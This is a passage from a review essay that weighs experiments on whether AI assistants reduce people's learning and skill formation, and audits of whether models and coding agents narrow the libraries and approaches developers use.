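Two individual questions showed clearer gaps. The ChatGPT group did much worse on a question about reading a nutrition label, although the two groups had been almost level on it before the study, at 64% for ChatGPT and 62% for Google. Some ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they never saw a real label, which may explain the gap. On a question comparing animal and plant protein, 21% of ChatGPT users and 57% of Google users were right. One participant noted that ChatGPT answered as if everyone ate meat.

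These explanations are plausible, and they involve missing examples and one-sided content more than a lack of effort. But the researchers tested nine multiple-choice questions separately, so one or two might show a gap by chance. A cautious correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the two questions that showed a gap had values of 0.01 and 0.04.

The number of people who left the study is a bigger problem. Each group began with 40 people, but the ChatGPT group lost 26 and the Google group lost 19. Some gave up because the diaries and screenshots were too much work, and the researchers removed others whose entries were consistently poor. Random assignment makes the original groups comparable, but not necessarily the people who remain. Of those who finished, 57% of the ChatGPT group had been to college or university, compared with 76% of the Google group. It is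 somewhat reassuring that they did about equally well on three nutrition questions at the start. It's unclear which group's scores benefited more from the dropouts. If the people who learned least from ChatGPT left, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected chatbot users to learn less than search users but found no evidence that they did. They assigned 194 people to research one of four debated topics, such as whether to ban bottled water or require school uniforms. Half used a search engine built for the study, and half used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Before and after their research, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position.

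After the task, chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users listed 2.58 (p = 0.55). On a four-point scale for the quality of reasoning, chatbot users averaged 2.82 and search users 2.85 (p = 0.77). The groups also did not differ in how much they thought they had learned, how much they trusted the information or how often they changed their minds.

A result like this can mean there is no difference or the study was too small to detect one. The published figures allow a rough check. The 95% confidence interval for new arguments runs from about 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more. A shortfall of 0.4 arguments is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a moderate harm on this measure is unlikely. For reasoning, the interval extends to a shortfall of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is still smaller than the point estimate in the nutrition study.

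The count of new arguments may include some that participants already knew, because most people have heard the arguments about school uniforms and could list some after the task that they had left out before. Yu and colleagues had planned to subtract the number of arguments listed before the task from the number listed after, but most participants did not repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted only new ones. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring, and its scores agreed closely with a researcher's on samples of 20 responses.

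The Bentley students also did about equally well with either tool. They wrote an essay on the topic before and after a learning period of up to ten minutes, and two science teachers marked the essays without knowing which tool each student had used. Essays improved with both tools, and the total marks afterwards did not differ significantly (p = 0.78). But with only 20 students, the experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage for either tool. Students could consult their notes, so the essays reflect what they had collected as well as what they had learned.

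Essays written after using ChatGPT scored higher for accuracy than those written after using Google, at 4.08 out of 5 against 3.60. Accuracy was one of seven qualities marked and the difference may be due to chance, but people worried about invented facts would expect the opposite. A plagiarism checker matched an average of 12.7% of the text in the Google essays to existing sources, compared with 1.9% in the ChatGPT essays, which is some evidence against the idea that search makes people put things into their own words. The Google figure varied widely between students, so a few heavy copiers probably account for much of it.

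One experiment found that access to a chatbot helped. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. All could use the web, and a random half could also use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) or other AI tools. All the students then took a five-question test without help.

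Students without access to AI got 56.3% of the questions right on average. Those with access scored 6.3 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, but they also cheated more. Based on proctors' observations and students' own admissions, the cheating rate was 5% without AI access and 12.6 percentage points higher with it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25 standard deviations, or about 40% of the gain. This estimate relies on assumptions about why cheaters scored as they did, so the remaining 0.15 is also uncertain.

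About a week later, the students took a longer test, again without help. Those who had been given access to AI still scored 3.7 percentage points higher. Contractor and Reyes report this difference as 0.20 standard deviations in their detailed results but 0.27 in their introduction. The smaller figure fits the percentages better and is significant only at the 10% level. They also describe the first set of essays as better in the draft's summary, though the detailed results show no significant effect on essay quality.

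This is the only one of these experiments to report a test a week later, and its results don't support the fear that knowledge from a chatbot fades quickly. The one hint of fading came from students with low grades, whose scores rose by 0.40 standard deviations with AI access on the first day but by only 0.03 a week later. The experiment was too small to test such subgroups reliably.

### Why the results differ

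Differences in time spent learning may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, LLM users spent less time learning and gave worse advice. The students at Bentley and Middlebury spent about as long with a chatbot as without one, and neither experiment found an overall disadvantage to using it. In the study of debated topics, chatbot users spent 8.0 minutes and search users 5.5, and the chatbot users did no worse. They came up with about a quarter fewer new arguments per minute, perhaps because the chatbot's replies were long.

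These experiments differ in many other ways, so the pattern could be a coincidence. If it isn't, people may learn less from summaries mainly because they stop reading sooner. Melumad and Yun kept the facts identical, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because people can spend less time on the same facts when they come in a summary. To test it, researchers would have to hold both the facts and the time spent constant. Most people stop once they have an answer, so the loss would also occur in everyday use, but they could avoid it by reading on.

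People's own sense of what they have learned is a poor measure of learning. At Middlebury, AI access raised test scores but not students' ratings of their own knowledge. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* also describes an experiment in which ChatGPT raised students' self-reported engagement, but they scored lower on a test than students using traditional methods. Students' expectations were even less accurate. Middlebury students who had not had AI thought it would have earned them 2.5 more correct answers on the ten-question test, but the actual gain was about 0.4. Melumad and Yun's finding that LLM users felt they had learned less is therefore weaker evidence than the advice participants wrote.

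Topics differ in how much people can gain from reading several sources. Someone who knows little about nutrition can read several websites and learn principles and examples that a personal meal plan leaves out. More reading may add little for a person with a firm opinion on vegetarianism. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people who started with strong opinions listed fewer new arguments and reasoned less well, whichever tool they used. Similarly, a developer may gain more from reading several sources about an unfamiliar library than about a choice between two programming languages she has argued about for years.

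Motivation probably also plays a part. The Middlebury students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and every correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Melumad and Yun's participants got the same pay however good their advice was. The copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues also suggested that the intention to learn matters. Similarly, Melumad is concerned about passive use of chatbots, not about the technology itself, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026).

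The Middlebury experiment also tested something slightly different from the others, because its students could add ChatGPT to their usual resources without having to give up web search. About 31% of those with permission to use the provided ChatGPT account didn't use it. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a way to combine the two tools, in which students use AI to clarify a problem or suggest search terms and then check the facts with a search engine. Melumad and Yun's experiment with live links suggests that many people won't check the facts unless they have a reason to.

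How students used ChatGPT at Middlebury may have mattered more than whether they had it. Of those with access, 44% said they used it to explain concepts and 16% to draft text, although the chat logs contain more drafting than students reported. Students who mainly asked for explanations or feedback scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on the first test than students without access, but their essays were no better. Those who mainly had it draft text produced clearly better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote on their own a week later. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

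## Experiments that take the assistant away and test the person

The tests in the previous section were mostly about facts and arguments. Developers also need practical skills, such as finding out why a program fails. To measure these skills, researchers let people work with an assistant, then take it away and test how well they work without it.

### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 developers who had to use Trio, a Python library they had never used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. It is less well known than the standard alternative, judging by the number of Stack Overflow questions about each, and it involves ideas that people don't learn from ordinary Python.

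After a short warm-up without AI, the developers had up to 35 minutes to write two programs. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The experiment compares web search alone with web search plus an assistant, which is close to the choice a developer has at work.

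Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, on seven concepts from the tasks. The developers had to find bugs, work out what a piece of code did, or show that they understood an idea behind the library. They didn't have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want to penalise mistakes in syntax, which anyone could look up. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and whose fellowship programme supported Shen, the developers knew a quiz was coming. The researchers also told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

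Developers with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Cohen's d was 0.738 (p = 0.010), but with only 26 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true loss could be slight or very large. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the sample as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

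Developers with the assistant were about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). Four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished, so the averages may understate the time saved.

Shen and Tamkin think that errors explain much of the difference in learning. In the screen recordings, they counted a median of three errors per person without the assistant and one with it. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for it. A developer who sees the resulting warning has to work out how Trio handles waiting, which was a topic on the quiz. This explanation fits the idea of desirable difficulties, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary how many errors people encountered.

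Unlike the Middlebury students, these developers had some sense of how much they had learned. Those who had the assistant rated their learning lower, and some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

### What the pilots showed

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies before the main experiment. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. In the third pilot, the recordings showed people scrolling between quiz questions to find the answer to one in the wording of another, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages.

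The same problem may have gone undetected in other online experiments. If some people in the control group secretly use AI, the comparison will usually understate the difference AI makes.

In the fourth pilot, with 20 people, the assistant made people much faster (d = 1.11) but lowered their quiz scores by even more (d = 1.7). Many of those without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, and only 60% finished both tasks. For the main study, the researchers added syntax hints to the instructions, and the time saving was no longer significant. The pilot was tiny, but perhaps much of the time saved in it came from not having to look up syntax, which few developers would mind forgetting.

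### Whether the speed makes up for the loss

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, argues that the experiment's results hide a gain in speed from using the assistant. Nine of the 26 people with the assistant retyped its code by hand, and four more mixed retyping with pasting. If you leave these people out, he writes, the AI users were 25% faster. Retyping doesn't seem to have taught them anything, since they did no better on the quiz than people who pasted.

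This is a fair point about what a developer could gain, because she can always paste. It is weaker as an estimate of the assistant's effect, because Goedecke drops people from one group for something they did after random assignment and keeps everyone in the other. Those who pasted may also have been in the greatest hurry.

Goedecke is also puzzled by the choice of GPT-4o, which was already old. The model's age matters less here than in the experiments on accuracy, because GPT-4o could solve both tasks. A newer model might have answered faster, though probably not more accurately.

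His other argument is that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they get through more tasks. If a developer learns 75% as much from each task with AI as without it, she breaks even by doing a third more tasks in the same time. The experiment allows a rough check. Four developers left all the coding to the assistant and took 19.5 minutes, compared with an average of about 25 for those without it, so they could have done about 28% more tasks. But they scored 39% on the quiz, 58% of the score of the group without AI, so they would have needed to do over 70% more tasks to learn as much. The true figure would be higher, because part of everyone's score came from guessing and what they already knew.

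Goedecke thinks it is obvious that people learn less when they hand the whole problem to a model. He points out that engineers are paid to ship software and may have to set aside time to study their code, as doctors do for professional development.

### Six ways of using the assistant

The 50% average covers people who used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six groups by what they asked and how often.

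| What the developer did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant debug or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the code to the assistant | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
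| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Of the 24 people in these groups, the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12 averaged about 69%, slightly more than the developers who had no assistant. On these figures, the first 12 account for the whole gap between the AI users and the developers without an assistant.

The table is weak evidence about how best to use an assistant, because the groups are tiny (the 86% is the average of two people) and the developers chose how to use the assistant. A developer who already has some understanding of asynchronous programming can ask a good conceptual question and will also do well on the quiz, while one who is lost will paste the error back in and ask for another fix. The 24% may therefore partly reflect developers who were struggling before they asked for help. Anthropic likewise says that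 the analysis does not establish that the way people used AI caused their scores.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant did. A person using a chat assistant still has to decide what to ask, put the code in the right place and run it. Some developers spent several minutes rereading the instructions to write a single question, which may have taught them something. An agent can write the code, run it and fix its own errors, so the developer might never see the warnings from which the control group learned how Trio works.

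That reasoning is plausible, but it extrapolates from a chat assistant to agents. People can ask an agent to explain its work too, and the two developers who did best had let the assistant write the code first. The 17-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much developers lose by working with agents, though those who accept the agent's work without reading it probably do lose something.

### Fractions and reading without the assistant

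Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger online experiments with 1,222 people in total. They asked the control groups not to use AI or Google, so the experiments can show how using an assistant compares with working alone, but not with searching the web.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and building up to problems with three steps. A randomly chosen group could use a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed, and everyone did three more problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and people could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of how readily people give up.

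People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% for those who had worked alone.

However, the researchers had excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could meet the second requirement by copying from the assistant. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so they tended to remove weaker people from the control group and leave them in the AI group. This might account for the entire gap. If none of the excluded people would have solved any of the last three problems, putting them back would bring both groups to about 55%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed the second experiment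 to fix it.

This time, 667 people first did three easy problems without help. The researchers excluded those who solved none of them or failed an attention check, which removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen. The researchers removed it before the final problems so that both groups' screens changed in a similar way.

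In the second experiment, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (d = 0.20, p = 0.019). This is about one more failure in every 17 problems, a much smaller effect than in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.239). The second experiment is the better evidence, and it supports the claim in the paper's title about independent performance more than the one about persistence.

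The third experiment found a clearer effect on both accuracy and skipping. In this experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts, like those in American college entrance tests. After five questions with or without the assistant, they had three more to answer alone. The AI group got 76% of these right and the control group 89% (p = 0.007). The AI group also skipped 8% of them, compared with 1% for the control group (p = 0.008). Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip.

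The control group's lead in this experiment probably has more to do with effort than with practice, because few people become much better readers by answering five questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to find unaided work more of a strain, and may also miss the chance to find out what they can do. Both explanations are reasonable, but participants were paid a fixed fee and may simply not have felt like reading closely once the assistant was gone.

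### Who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant.

| Group | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the assistant | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who had worked alone, and those who asked for answers did worse. This pattern looks similar to the one in Shen and Tamkin's table, but on a larger scale. The four groups had performed similarly on the easy problems at the start, so they are less likely to have differed in ability.

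People who had the assistant but didn't use it did 12 points better than the control group, even though both groups had worked through the problems themselves. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, in ways that three easy problems were too crude a test to reveal. People who asked for answers did 12 points worse than the control group, and some of that gap could have a similar cause. To find out how much, researchers would have to decide at random who gets answers and who gets hints.

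Liu and colleagues also report that people who asked for answers did worse on the final problems than on the easy ones they had started with. The easy problems had one step each, while two of the final three had two or three steps, so the drop isn't evidence that they had lost a skill. The control group did as well on the harder problems as on the easy ones, presumably because they had practised in between, while the people who asked for answers had skipped most of the practice.

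### Consultants doing data scientists' work

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues came closer to comparing a chatbot with the older ways of looking things up. In spring 2024 they recruited consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where several of the researchers worked. They trained a random half to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 for technical problems, and the rest to use Google, Stack Overflow and similar sites.

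Each consultant then spent up to 90 minutes on each of two tasks outside their usual work, drawn from a set of three. The three tasks were to clean and combine data in Python, answer questions about statistics and machine learning, and build a model of how predictable football matches were. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. Of the 573 people who began, 487 completed two tasks.

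On the coding task, the ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the group with Google and Stack Overflow, and came within 14 points of BCG's data scientists, who did the tasks without AI. The ChatGPT group's lead over the search group was about 20 points on statistics and 17 on prediction. Among people who finished, those with ChatGPT took about 9 minutes less on coding and 14 minutes less on prediction, but no less time on statistics. For beginners doing unfamiliar technical work, this is much stronger evidence for chatbots over search and forums than the small programming experiments from 2023 and 2024.

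Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group did no better than the others. In Fortune (2024), the researchers wrote that ChatGPT had "augmented" the consultants but had not "reskilled" them. They compared it to an exoskeleton, which helps people lift more while they wear it but doesn't make them stronger.

The results don't show that the consultants would have learned more without ChatGPT, although the image implies it. On the five questions, the differences ranged from 7.5 points in favour of the search group to 4.9 in favour of the ChatGPT group, and averaged almost exactly zero. The researchers hadn't asked these questions beforehand, so it's possible that neither group learned anything. The questions were also a crude measure, and one just asked for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. Nobody had to repeat the coding task without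 ChatGPT, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much of the consultants' new ability disappeared. Most of it probably did, given how badly the search group had done on the same task.

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, people without the assistant clearly learned more. Prior knowledge may explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin's developers used Python every week, and most finished the tasks unaided. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics, and no one in the search group got the coding task completely right. Bjork and Bjork warned that a difficulty only helps learners who have enough background to respond to it.

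The ChatGPT group did have one clear disadvantage. After up to three hours with the tool, these consultants were worse than the search group at judging where it would fail, which makes it easier to accept a wrong answer. All participants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. For four problems that GPT-4 almost never solved, the ChatGPT group's estimates were between 5 and 10 points higher than the search group's.

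### How long the difference lasts

Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Wiles and colleagues all tested people soon after they had used the assistant. The first two found that people learned less, or tried less hard, in one session. Liu and colleagues warn that if the effects accumulate over months or years of daily use, they may be "profound and difficult to reverse". But their experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and they say they don't know whether the effect would persist for even a few hours.

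In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui tested students after a longer delay. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, and the others could use textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search. About 45 days later, he invited them back without saying why and gave them a 20-question test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right, and the others got 68.5% (d = 0.68, p = 0.002).

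This is some evidence of a lasting difference, but the study has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, in about equal numbers from each group. Each student prepared one topic but the test covered all of them, so many questions may have been about things a student had only heard from classmates. Barcaui also didn't check whether the students in the comparison group had avoided AI.

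The ChatGPT group also reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap fell from 1.1 to 0.65 points out of ten and remained statistically significant. That adjustment is unreliable because the two groups' hours barely overlapped, leaving few students to compare at the same number of hours. The study-time figures are also inconsistent, since the averages and spreads imply a test statistic of about 11, but the paper reports 4.9. Reduced study time may well explain much of Barcaui's result, since the Middlebury students did not study less when they had AI and showed no comparable loss in performance.

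Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group also forgot faster. But he did not test the students when they finished studying, and he starts both groups' forgetting curves at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate.

None of these experiments could detect deskilling, which means losing a skill rather than failing to learn one. The developers had never used Trio, and the consultants were new to data science. Most people in the fraction experiments had learned fractions at school, but a quarter of an hour is too short to lose that skill. Budzyń and colleagues provide a better test of deskilling because they observed endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced AI.

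### Results from programming courses

Studies that last for weeks give some idea of whether losses in single sessions add up. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 studies of programming with and without generative AI, from a search up to December 2025. Some of the same researchers later ran the fraction experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling*, which cites the pooled results alongside a finding by Bastani and colleagues that high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse on a later exam.

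In the meta-analysis, AI raised productivity by an average Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples) of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two was distinguishable from zero. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

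For learning, the researchers found ten studies with 1,069 participants, all of them school or university students. The average effect was 0.14, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.18 to 0.47). This average mixes two kinds of exam. In three of the studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and they did much better than students without it (an effect of 0.76). Only the other seven measured learning, because nobody could use AI in the exam, and their average effect was −0.06.

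The pooled effect of −0.06 is close to zero, but its interval runs from −0.36 to 0.24, so the studies are compatible with either a moderate loss from learning with AI or a small benefit. The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the number of participants, because only four of the ten studies were true experiments. In the other six, the students who used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

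Shen and Tamkin published their experiment too late for the meta-analysis to include it. Their effect of −0.74 is far below the average of −0.06, but the true effects in the studies of learning varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so one loss this large is consistent with that spread.

The courses also gave students more chances to catch up. Most lasted less than ten weeks and three lasted longer. That is enough time for a student who let ChatGPT write one exercise to meet the same idea again in the next. An exam at the end is another reason to review it. A developer with a working fix may have no such reason, so the average for students may make the effect on developers look better than it is.

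## Evidence on whether people meet fewer approaches

Chatbots may cause three kinds of narrowing, and each needs its own evidence. Individual narrowing means that one person sees fewer options than they would have found by searching. Group narrowing means that many people see the same options, even if each person sees many. Concentration means that people's attention goes to fewer websites, packages or brands.

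In an invented example, a version conflict has five workable fixes, and each lookup returns one of them. If a fix comes up with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent lookups is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The number of different fixes a developer can expect to see is the sum of these chances over all five fixes.

| Invented figures | Chances of fixes A to E | Different fixes in ten lookups | Chance that two people get the same fix |
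|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 40%, 25%, 15%, 12%, 8% | 4.0 | 27% |
| Assistant | 80%, 10%, 5%, 3%, 2% | 2.5 | 65% |

She would need about 37 lookups with the assistant to see as many different fixes as in ten searches. If she looks the problem up only once, she sees one fix with either tool, but developers as a group see less variety with the assistant. Two developers who each ask once are much more likely to get the same fix from the assistant than from search, as the last column (the sum of the squared probabilities) shows.

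Suppose an assistant gives fix A to 80 developers in 100, while search leads only 40 to it. If fix A is the best one, twice as many developers benefit with the assistant, but if it later turns out to have a security hole, 80 projects have the hole instead of 40. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) summarises an experiment that found a similar pattern in fiction, where ChatGPT made people's stories more creative individually but less diverse as a set.

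### What models choose by default

Audits repeatedly give a model the same kinds of request and tally its responses. They measure what models generate, not what people see or use.

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 525 Python tasks without naming a library. All eight relied most on NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, long-established tools for numbers, tables and charts. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries in total. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign of low diversity, since thousands of Python libraries are in wide use. But the tasks' reference solutions used only 34, so the models' totals are weak evidence of narrowing.

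Overuse of a library is better evidence. The models used NumPy in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt told them to use an external library, which may have raised the number, though other wordings produced similar preferences.

The researchers also had each model start several new projects, 100 times each. For a web server, 88% of the programs used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer library whose popularity was growing faster. Five other projects, such as a trading platform, needed speed or close control of the machine, which usually makes Python a poor choice. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model chose Rust, a fast language that prevents many memory errors.

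Those models are old now, but newer ones have strong defaults too. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code, a coding agent, to open-ended requests such as "add user authentication", using three of Anthropic's models. When Claude Code made a clear main choice, it picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release 94% of the time, and Stripe for payments 91% of the time. After Ong and Vikati separated JavaScript projects from Python ones, the three models had the same favourite in 18 of 20 categories.

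Claude Code's most frequent choices aren't always the established tools. It chose Vitest, a fairly new testing tool, 101 times and the older Jest 7 times. In 12 categories it often wrote its own code instead of using an existing product. A new model may therefore bring different defaults, but all its users would switch to them together.

Ong and Vikati acknowledge that their method can't show whether a tool is chosen because it is good or because it is common in the training data. They also had Claude Code identify the choices in its own answers. Their firm, Amplifying (2026), sells companies measurements of how often coding agents pick their products, so it benefits if these choices seem important.

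It is unclear how much variety people would gain by using different assistants. Enterprise DNA's *Coding agents disagree on vendors 58% of the time* reports a test of about 17,000 coding sessions run by Armature, a firm that, as Pinggy notes, also sells its services to toolmakers. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which different models produced similar content. Agents from different companies may well disagree about which database to use and still explain a version conflict in the same way.

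### Models against a page of search results

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared models directly with web search. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, split the replies into single claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the real, uneven mix. By this measure, the assistant in the invented example offers the equivalent of 2.1 equally common fixes, and the search engine 4.3.

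Every model's claims were less diverse than those in the top 40 Google results for the same topic. The gap has been shrinking, since newer models in most families made more diverse claims than older ones. Claims were also more diverse when models could draw on web pages, as many assistants now do.

Google's lead is better evidence about the pool of claims that a large group of users draws on than about whether one person sees more by searching, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages and no one asks a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways. The comparison therefore applies mainly to group narrowing. It also covered general topics, historical events and well-known people, not programming problems.

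*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) also found that leading models often give the same few standard answers when many others are valid.

### What people produce with an assistant

People can rewrite a model's suggestion, reject it or ask for another, so their finished work may be more varied than the model's output. In the most direct experiment on programmers, which was small, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, 2026) had 20 students write four short programs each, two with GitHub Copilot's chat assistant and two without it. The researchers converted each program to a vector and measured the distances between the vectors, much as Da Silva and colleagues did with forum answers.

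On algorithm problems, which set limits on running time or memory, the programs that students wrote with Copilot were 45% closer together than those written without it. Design tasks, such as building a calendar application, showed no clear difference. Students also spent less time coming up with ideas when they had Copilot, and one described a pressure to "just give up and ask for an answer".

Copilot also helped students get the right answer, with 32 of 40 programs correct compared with 18 of 40 without it. This makes the similarity harder to interpret, because an algorithm problem may have only one or two good solutions. Saghi and colleagues addressed this by excluding wrong solutions, but they seem to have kept partly correct ones. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 12 partly correct programs came from students working without Copilot. Half-working programs can differ in ways that have no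 value, so part of the lost variety may not have been useful.

Students without Copilot couldn't use the web either, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant narrows people's solutions more than search does. Students copying the same Stack Overflow answer might have written even more similar programs than those using Copilot.

Burtch studied finished work on a much larger scale, using 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The programs show how a default can spread. Programs that involve chance often set a "seed", a starting number that makes the results repeatable. Programmers generally treat the choice of number as unimportant, but many like 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. About 42% of the programs with a seed used 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 92% did by May 2026.

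Burtch then measured similarity in two ways, one sensitive to the wording of the code and the other to its purpose and approach. After ChatGPT's release, the code in each contest became more alike in wording, particularly in variable names and in the parts that load data and draw charts. Similarity in approach did not change significantly, and the calls to machine-learning algorithms did not become more alike. The results were much the same for people who were already competing before ChatGPT.

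Given these results, a large loss of variety in the contests is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches on one of Burtch's two measures. Contestants have a good reason to try something their rivals haven't, while most developers looking up an error do not.

Burtch attributes this to contestants choosing the algorithm themselves and leaving the details to the assistant, so that only the details converge. If so, the developer with the version conflict is more likely than a contestant to miss other approaches, because she wants the installer to run, may not care how, and so leaves the approach itself to the assistant. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) points out that developers who accept generated code also adopt its library versions, often without realising they had a choice.

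Evidence from visual design fits this explanation. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), 73 people with 73 different design problems had one AI tool make their designs. The tool produced only about a dozen distinct designs, despite explicit instructions to avoid a generic AI look. The participants were satisfied and felt that the work was theirs. Each saw a single design that met their need, and nobody can tell from one result that a group's designs have become more alike. Melumad and Yun's LLM users also wrote more similar advice than search users did, and they would have had the same difficulty noticing it.

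Ordinary software projects show no such general pattern. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) reports that changes in code similarity depended on the programming language and how the researchers measured similarity.

### Which packages developers build on

Package popularity reflects what developers adopt, which is closer to the question than what a model suggests. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) uses a natural experiment from before ChatGPT. Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, fully supported Python but not R, another language for data analysis. In October 2021, the number of people with access to Copilot jumped from under 5,000 to about 100,000. The paper compares how 1,351 packages available in both languages fared in each one afterward.

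Package use in Python projects became more concentrated relative to R projects. The loss of variety was about 3%, equivalent to going from 961 equally popular packages to 933. A comparison of Rust and Haskell showed the same pattern. Stars and forks, which users can add or create without building anything on a package, showed no such concentration. Developers may still be looking at as wide a range of packages as before while building on a narrower one.

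Batikas also had models similar to Copilot complete the lines of code that load a package. The models favoured, by a factor of 2.33, the quarter of packages that projects already relied on most. This makes it more plausible that Copilot caused the concentration. But the estimated effect on concentration is for access to Copilot, not use of it. Accepting a suggestion while typing is also different from asking a chatbot which package to use.

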